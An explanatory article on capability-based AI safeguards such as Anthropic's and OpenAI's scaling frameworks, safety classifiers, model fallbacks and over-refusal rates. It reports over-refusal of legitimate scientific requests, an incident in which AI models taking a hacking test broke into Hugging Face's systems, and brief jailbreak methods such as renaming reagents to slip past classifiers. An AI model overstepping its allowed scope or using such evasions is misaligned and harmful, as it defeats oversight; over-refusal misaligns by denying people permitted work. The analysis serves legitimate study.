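# Capability-based AI safeguards and their effect on refusals and enforcement

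## What does it mean to tie safeguards to a model's capabilities?

Capability-based safeguards are protections that an AI developer adds to a model because of what the model can do. The developer describes in advance a level of ability that it considers dangerous, usually in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It then tests new models and applies stricter protections to any that have reached that level or may have reached it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and about a dozen companies had one by early 2026. Few users read these policies. They are more likely to encounter the effects, such as a chatbot declining a question, a weaker model answering it, or the company asking for proof of identity.

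Two Claude models from 2026 show how this works. If a chemist asks Claude Opus 5 for help designing a molecule based on a toxin, it will normally answer. If the chemist asks Opus 5.5, its more capable successor, the same question, an automated check stops the request and sends it to Opus 5 instead. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, this happens with virology, toxicology and molecular design requests that could help both researchers and attackers. Anthropic attributes the switch to the newer model's "increases in capabilities over Opus 5". The chemist sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer, and the conversation stays with Opus 5 unless the chemist changes it back.

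If someone asks Opus 5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), the request may go to the still older Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore judges models field by field, and the same model can be weak enough to answer freely in biology but too strong to do so in cybersecurity.

### The if-then rule

Tying safeguards to a model's capabilities means making a conditional promise, called a capability-based commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes the rule roughly as follows. If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. To work, the rule needs a capability threshold (the stated level of dangerous ability), a way to test whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard that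 then becomes mandatory.

In Karnofsky's example about weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

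It is hard to test whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in organism, though such trials are slow and expensive. In 2024 the usual test was much simpler, often a set of questions about biology or chemistry. Because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, a model that does badly is probably not dangerous, but a good score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer applies the safeguard when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

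Reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but that this was not enough to show high risk, and that a longer laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. It applied the safeguards anyway. In practice, then, developers often apply safeguards when they can no longer rule out high risk, a considerably easier condition to meet than showing that the risk is high.

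The safeguard in the Carnegie example requires the developer to release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined attacker from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove its training to refuse. Users notice only the protections on the released model.

### Rules about uses, users and harms

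Developers also have rules that don't depend on a model's capabilities. An acceptable use policy forbids certain purposes whichever model the customer uses. Other rules depend on who the user is. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A developer can also wait until harm occurs and then respond. Karnofsky thought this might work better than any advance commitment for risks that build up over many small incidents.

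In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would stop handling persuasion risks under its capability framework. It relies instead on its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A capability rule has the advantage of taking effect before anyone has done anything wrong. But it applies to everyone who uses the model, and a finding about the model provides no information about any individual user. The developer still has to look at what each request asks for to decide whether to block it. The capability finding determines how strict the content filter is, and the developer makes exceptions for some users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

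### From a capability finding to a blocked request

The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers would help both legitimate professionals and attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker could make much the same request for help with either task.

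Developers fear that such requests will produce uplift, meaning help to a malicious actor beyond what other sources already provide. A model that repeats a toxicology textbook provides no uplift, but one that could work out from a photograph why an experiment failed might provide a lot. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could have cited a rival's dangerous model as proof that its own added nothing. By 2026, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Mythos 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model) that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

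Developers catch dangerous requests with safety classifiers, which are automated systems, separate from the main model and smaller, that score requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. On the Opus and Fable models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so someone who attaches a virology paper and asks for a summary may trigger a block even if their message doesn't mention viruses.

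A blocked request can end in a refusal or a fallback. In a refusal, the user gets no substantive answer. For example, Anthropic refuses when someone tries to make Claude write out its internal reasoning word for word. The main model can also refuse by itself, because developers train it to turn down harmful requests. In a fallback, a less capable model answers instead, as Opus 5 did for the chemist. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking requests.

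Over-refusal means refusing or downgrading a request that the policy meant to allow. Anthropic tells users that Opus 5.5 will help them interpret lab results, so if a classifier sent a question about a cholesterol reading to Opus 5, that would be an over-refusal. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, which means it deliberately blocks some probably harmless content because it is close to something dangerous. It counts these blocks as false positives too, so the term can cover both classifier mistakes and the company's deliberate choices, and users can't tell which of the two blocked their request.

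The margin exists partly because of jailbreaks, inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards. An attacker might present a dangerous procedure as a scene in a novel, or as a routine step in drug research. If the cut-off were set exactly where harmful content begins, a slight disguise would be enough to get a harmful request past it.

### Where the idea came from

The research group ARC Evals, now METR, developed the idea in 2023, and much of the thinking came from Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers for limits, protections and tests, which correspond to the parts of the if-then rule. It also asked them to be ready to pause and to let outsiders check that they were keeping their commitments.

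Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published that explanation. It set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at ASL-1, and Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help. ASL-3 required tighter security, automated detection of misuse, and testing in which world-class experts tried and failed to extract dangerous help. The policy also raised the possibility of special access for vetted researchers, with cancer research as the example. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later.

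Under that policy, Anthropic assigned levels according to a model's underlying knowledge, whether or not safety training kept the model from revealing it. Training a model to refuse more reliably could therefore never lower its level, only help meet that level's requirements. This rule explains a good deal about what users see today.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, followed on 18 December. OpenAI (2023) began it by saying that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks had "fallen far short of where we need to be". The framework graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once its protections were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind came next, in 2024, with its Critical Capability Levels. It listed possible protections but would decide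 case by case which ones a given level required.

The British government issued a list of good practices for "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, according to *Responsible Scaling* by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues. By the autumn of 2024, sixteen companies had pledged to write frameworks of this type. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had done so by early 2026, and noted that laws in California, New York and the European Union had built on these frameworks.

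### The reasons their authors gave

The simplest argument was that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes "safeguards that scale with potential risks". Karnofsky argued that, by the same logic, models without the dangerous ability should be exempt from the burdensome precautions. He and METR both saw a political advantage in this. People who expected dangerous AI soon could support the rule because it would apply soon, and people who thought the danger remote could support it because, if they were right, it would require little beyond some testing. In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic also reassured its customers with a promise that it would not alter current uses of Claude.

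The policy was also meant to create a deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that nobody can predict when a model will develop a particular dangerous skill, and asked his audience to imagine cars that might gain a dangerous new power with each model year. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he explained that missing a deadline under the policy would directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time, and that safety and security teams had already had to increase hiring.

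There is some evidence that tying safeguards to capabilities encourages developers to build them. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build the classifiers it switched on in May 2025 to guard against chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the classifiers do exist, and some other developers have built similar ones. Such a policy can also create the opposite incentive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly because expensive requirements had discouraged it from declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

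### What the policies leave unspecified

All of these arguments are about risk and protection, so they are little help to a user who wants to know how often a harmless question will go unanswered. METR's worry about false alarms concerned tests that wrongly declare a whole model dangerous. Karnofsky came closer to the user's question in 2024, when he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without training them to refuse nearly everything.

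The early standards focused much more on preventing harmful answers than on avoiding unnecessary refusals. Amodei said that a released ASL-3 model "must never produce" information that adds to the risk of mass-casualty weapons, even when experts try to extract it. A developer could meet that standard with a very precise classifier that blocked little else, or with a crude one that blocked most of biology. Either would have satisfied the 2023 policy, because its deployment measures set no limit on the number of harmless requests turned away. The policy did set numbers for other requirements, specifying that tests should follow every fourfold increase in effective computing power and that ASL-3 records should last at least 30 days. OpenAI's 2025 announcement requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it also sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests.

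A model's refusal rate can change a great deal while the finding about its capabilities stays the same. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. In August it released a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests, though the model's capabilities had not changed.

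## What do the policies require, and when does a requirement take effect?

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold mainly covers helping novices with existing weapons, and the higher one mainly covers developing new ones. The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

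| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | What then applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The existing ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred top specialists | Develop and use new weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
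| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Strong safeguards before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model and its tools can do all the work | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new biological one unaided | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

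OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compares the model's help with novel weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates serve the same purpose as the exclusion of rivals' models in Anthropic's first policy.

### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, each threshold required a named set of safeguards. A model that could help novices make weapons had to meet the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. Anthropic also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Public release required intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, but access controls and monitoring were enough for sufficiently trusted users.

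Version 3.0 dropped the fixed levels for future models because Anthropic had found that a list of controls drawn up in advance was "overly rigid". For each threshold, it now sets out what the company plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The industry recommendations mostly call for a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. They leave the developer to work out how to achieve that.

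Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections already in place. They include safety classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones Anthropic deployed, exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic may change the details, but it plans to keep the measures equally or more robust over time. As in 2023, the policy sets no limit on how much harmless material the classifiers may block. It also did not require the August retraining that reduced biology fallbacks.

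The higher threshold probably matters more to researchers. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic extends the protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases", which the policy doesn't list. Someone copying a known weapon needs help with a fairly small number of agents and procedures, but a team inventing a new one might ask about molecular design or how viruses change, which many working scientists might also ask about. Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in May 2026, the month before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it more closely matched the threat the company had in mind.

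Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decisions. They approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. A developer could consider the harm from wrongful refusals in such an assessment, though the policy doesn't require this.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

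OpenAI also has thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. For its third category, models that speed up AI research, OpenAI requires only better security at the High level.

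OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with older tools.

To determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance which scores suggest that it may have. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would make the model seem less capable than it is. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the results along with other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

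OpenAI must have High safeguards in place before it releases a model, and Critical safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Both must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and refusals are only one way to do this. OpenAI can also argue that its monitoring will catch attackers before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. In principle, it could satisfy its framework with fewer refusals and more monitoring or identity checks.

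The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to favour steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is the closest the framework comes to restricting over-refusal, and it sets no numerical limit.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much like the other two. The company runs early-warning tests designed to flag a model before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches a level linked to misuse, the company must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must approve the safety case before the model's general release.

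Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and identifies the scenarios that could produce them. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of those scenarios. If a model gave significant help, Meta would hold it back until the company had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the top level harder to reach than OpenAI's, because Meta could point to other tools that would do the same job.

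xAI did set a number. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, it made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning questions about biological and chemical weapons that it is supposed to refuse. That is a minimum refusal rate of about 95 percent on a chosen set of dangerous questions. It is easier to check than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently, but it depends heavily on which questions xAI puts in the set. As with Anthropic's 2023 standard, a crude filter could meet it.

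### Acting before the evidence is in

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, and to act if it couldn't. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models would give novices serious help with weapons, but in May 2025 it could not do the same for Claude Opus 4, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It later called such inconclusive results a "zone of ambiguity".

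The choice of trigger makes a large difference to users. Suppose a company estimates from its tests that a new model has a 30 percent chance of having reached the threshold for dangerous capability. If strict safeguards apply only when a model *has reached* the threshold, the company releases this one with the ordinary filter, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. If they apply whenever the company *cannot rule out* that a model has reached the threshold, the company releases it with the strict filter. In seven out of ten such cases, users would face the strict filter on a model that didn't need it.

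The less a company can learn about its models, the more of them it has to treat as dangerous, so poor tests lead to more refusals. Accepting those refusals may well be reasonable when the alternative is a chance of mass casualties. But better tests could reduce them without any change in the classifiers or in the company's tolerance for risk.

Anthropic faced the same problem outside biology. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

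Under the current policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold if it observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress or expects it to do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

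According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it. Most of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold are internal, such as logging all critical development work. The measure most relevant to users is a plan to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bounty programmes.

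### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, received both kinds of finding in less than a month. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

OpenAI took several measures because of that doubt alone. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It also increased testing of its safeguards and delayed parts of the release.

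On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

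These are strong results, but the threshold refers to *many* hardened critical systems, and the post describes only a few in detail. OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same on others. The framework allows this because it calls for a judgement based on all the evidence rather than a set test score.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding. The company had begun most of the precautions while it was still unsure, so the formal finding mainly confirmed what it was already doing.

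It is less clear how closely OpenAI followed its rule to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after an earlier incident, when other OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI could argue that these requirements satisfied the rule, but development never stopped completely, and OpenAI was applying the rule to itself.

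In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but the September finding still used the 2025 definition. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases and a review both before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released.

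For Astra, OpenAI required safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against hardened systems, and that quickly contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warned, without giving a figure, that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended and would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported, also without a figure, that Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

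### How firmly the promises bind

Companies can rewrite their own policies, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Some changes came just before a requirement would have applied. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3, dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) than through theft. That may be right, but it also means relying more on the filters that users encounter.

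Version 3.0 made the largest change. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to follow its own plans whatever other companies do, but "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If only the careful companies stopped, companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

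The remaining promises to delay depend partly on competitors and apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in.

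OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* when version 3.0 came out that he was concerned about losing clear thresholds, because danger could then grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a commitment that lapses when competitors don't share it gives the least protection when competition is fiercest.

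Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the main purpose of these policies was always to make companies work urgently on protections, and that this never required ironclad commitments, only that a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard. The new policy keeps some of that pressure by having Anthropic publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them, although it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

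Events in November 2026 give some support to each side. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident. So it seems a company can slow down without a binding rule, as Karnofsky's argument suggests. But Anthropic chose the timing and length of the pause itself, amid protests and public criticism from safety researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wanted legislators to adopt.

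Little of this loosening affects refusals. Anthropic intends to carry out some of its plans whatever its competitors do, including those for its biology and chemistry classifiers. The promises it weakened were mostly about when it would stop building or releasing models.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

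New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories must define levels of risk and decide in advance which they will accept. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

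Regulators may use different documents from the policies that companies promote to the public. Anthropic addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover the Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and noted that the Preparedness Framework included practices the law does not require. Those extra practices are probably the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

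None of these laws limits how many harmless requests a developer may refuse. A developer may have to explain to a regulator why its safeguards allowed a dangerous answer, but if it blocks a legitimate virologist, the only consequence is an unhappy customer.

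## Why would a more capable model block more requests?

A harmful answer from a more capable model can do more damage, so its developer has reason to block requests that it would let a weaker model answer. But refusals don't necessarily rise with every new model, because a model's capabilities strongly affect some of the decisions that determine what gets blocked and hardly affect others. The developer decides which dangers to guard against, defines what content belongs to them, trains a classifier to recognise that content, and sets the cut-off for blocking it.

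### From a threat to a list of forbidden content

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists how people with only basic scientific training might use a model to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the work would be slow and prone to failure, and most of the danger would come from a model helping repeatedly over a long period. The company therefore designed its safeguards to prevent sustained assistance. It did not intend them to block requests for the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, but noted that they often did.

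Anthropic based the scope of the first classifiers on this picture of the threat, so they covered only biological weapons and only a "narrow range" of information about them. It then wrote a list, which it calls a constitution, of what the classifiers should block and allow. The constitution for Opus 4 had three parts: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the threat. Dual-use requests belong in the last group, and a developer can block or allow them without changing the model.

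*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The forbidden side covers obtaining, making and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and getting around the controls on their sale. The allowed side is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking, batteries and perfume, school laboratory procedures, and very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

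### From the list to a classifier

The researchers used the list of rules to produce training examples for classifiers. A version of Claude that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests and answers in every category, both forbidden and allowed. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data would include the same request in many forms. After adding harmless queries from contractors, they trained smaller language models to distinguish forbidden examples from allowed ones. SC Media reports that the training data for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers included "violative cyber exchanges" and attacks generated by Anthropic's automated testers.

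When Sharma and colleagues included examples based on the allowed side of the list, the classifiers became more than 40 percent better at catching attacks. This is probably because a classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry raises fewer false alarms, which allows a stricter cut-off. Topics missing from the allowed side tend to cause over-refusals. In early experiments, the researchers reduced these by adding the topics that the classifier kept wrongly blocking and retraining it.

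The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off, the system stopped the answer midway.

The researchers first set limits on false alarms, then tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. In multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limit was 5 percent for WildChat's single-turn queries, and 5 extra percentage points on a benchmark for over-refusal. The main model's capabilities are not part of this procedure. They influence whether the developer uses a classifier and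 what goes on its list, but the developer can keep the same limits on false alarms for a weak model and a strong one.

### What the 2025 classifiers cost

Anthropic's prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers designed it mainly to catch attacks, and it refused about 44 percent of traffic on the chat service Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. They then expanded the allowed list, recalibrated the cut-offs and used more varied training data. A new CBRN version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 percent. It also let through fewer attacks from a sample recorded against the prototype, although nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version.

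The version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Chemists had their requests blocked more often than the average user. Among 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers usually made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. They concluded that the small classifiers weren't capable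 enough in advanced chemistry, a problem that should shrink as classifiers improve.

For general use, Anthropic chose smaller classifiers than it had used in a public jailbreaking contest in February 2025, and it aimed for fewer false alarms. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the production system might therefore be less robust than the contest results implied.

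### A cheap first check

In the 2025 design, each classifier read only half of the conversation, so an attacker could tell Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier worked better but needed 50 percent more computing power.

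The safeguard screens exchanges in two stages to save money. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses only a little computing time and the user never notices it.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations. The model already computes these numbers as it reads and writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe, and refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe had flagged.

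The researchers also tried to keep single alarming words in harmless sentences from setting off the probe. During training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and penalised it heavily for confidently flagging harmless text.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
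| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1 percent more computation. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is a little under 1 percent. The final version was the hardest to jailbreak, but it refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

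Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system, which is correct when measured from 0.38 percent. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073 percent that the table lists for the previous generation. The two starting figures come from different systems. The 0.38 is the *increase* in refusals that the chemical-weapons classifiers caused in the 2025 sample. The 0.073 is the share of production traffic refused by the later team's own implementation of the two-classifier design, which covered all CBRN weapons. The later team had also set its cut-offs to refuse only 0.1 percent of WildChat, a much tighter limit than in 2025, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

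In September 2025, between the two papers, Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said, as quoted by CyberScoop, that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described them and by half since Opus 4 came out that May. A tenth of 0.38 percent is 0.038 percent, and half of 0.073 percent is about 0.037 percent, both very close to the exchange classifier's rate. If 0.073 percent is roughly the rate Opus 4 launched with, most of the fall in refusals came before the two-stage design, which mainly reduced the compute the protection needed.

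### Where the cut-off should be

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *c* be the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *L* the harm to expect from answering a harmful one. Answering then costs *p* × *L* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

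The right-hand side is the cut-off, which is about 0.1 percent if *c* is 1 and *L* is 1,000. If a more capable model raises *L* to 10,000, the cut-off falls to about 0.01 percent. A request with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful (0.05 percent) falls between the two cut-offs, so the developer should answer it with the weaker model and block it with the stronger one, even though the request and the person asking are the same.

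*L* includes only the harm that the answer adds, so a model's capabilities affect it through uplift. It can be close to zero even for a frightening topic.

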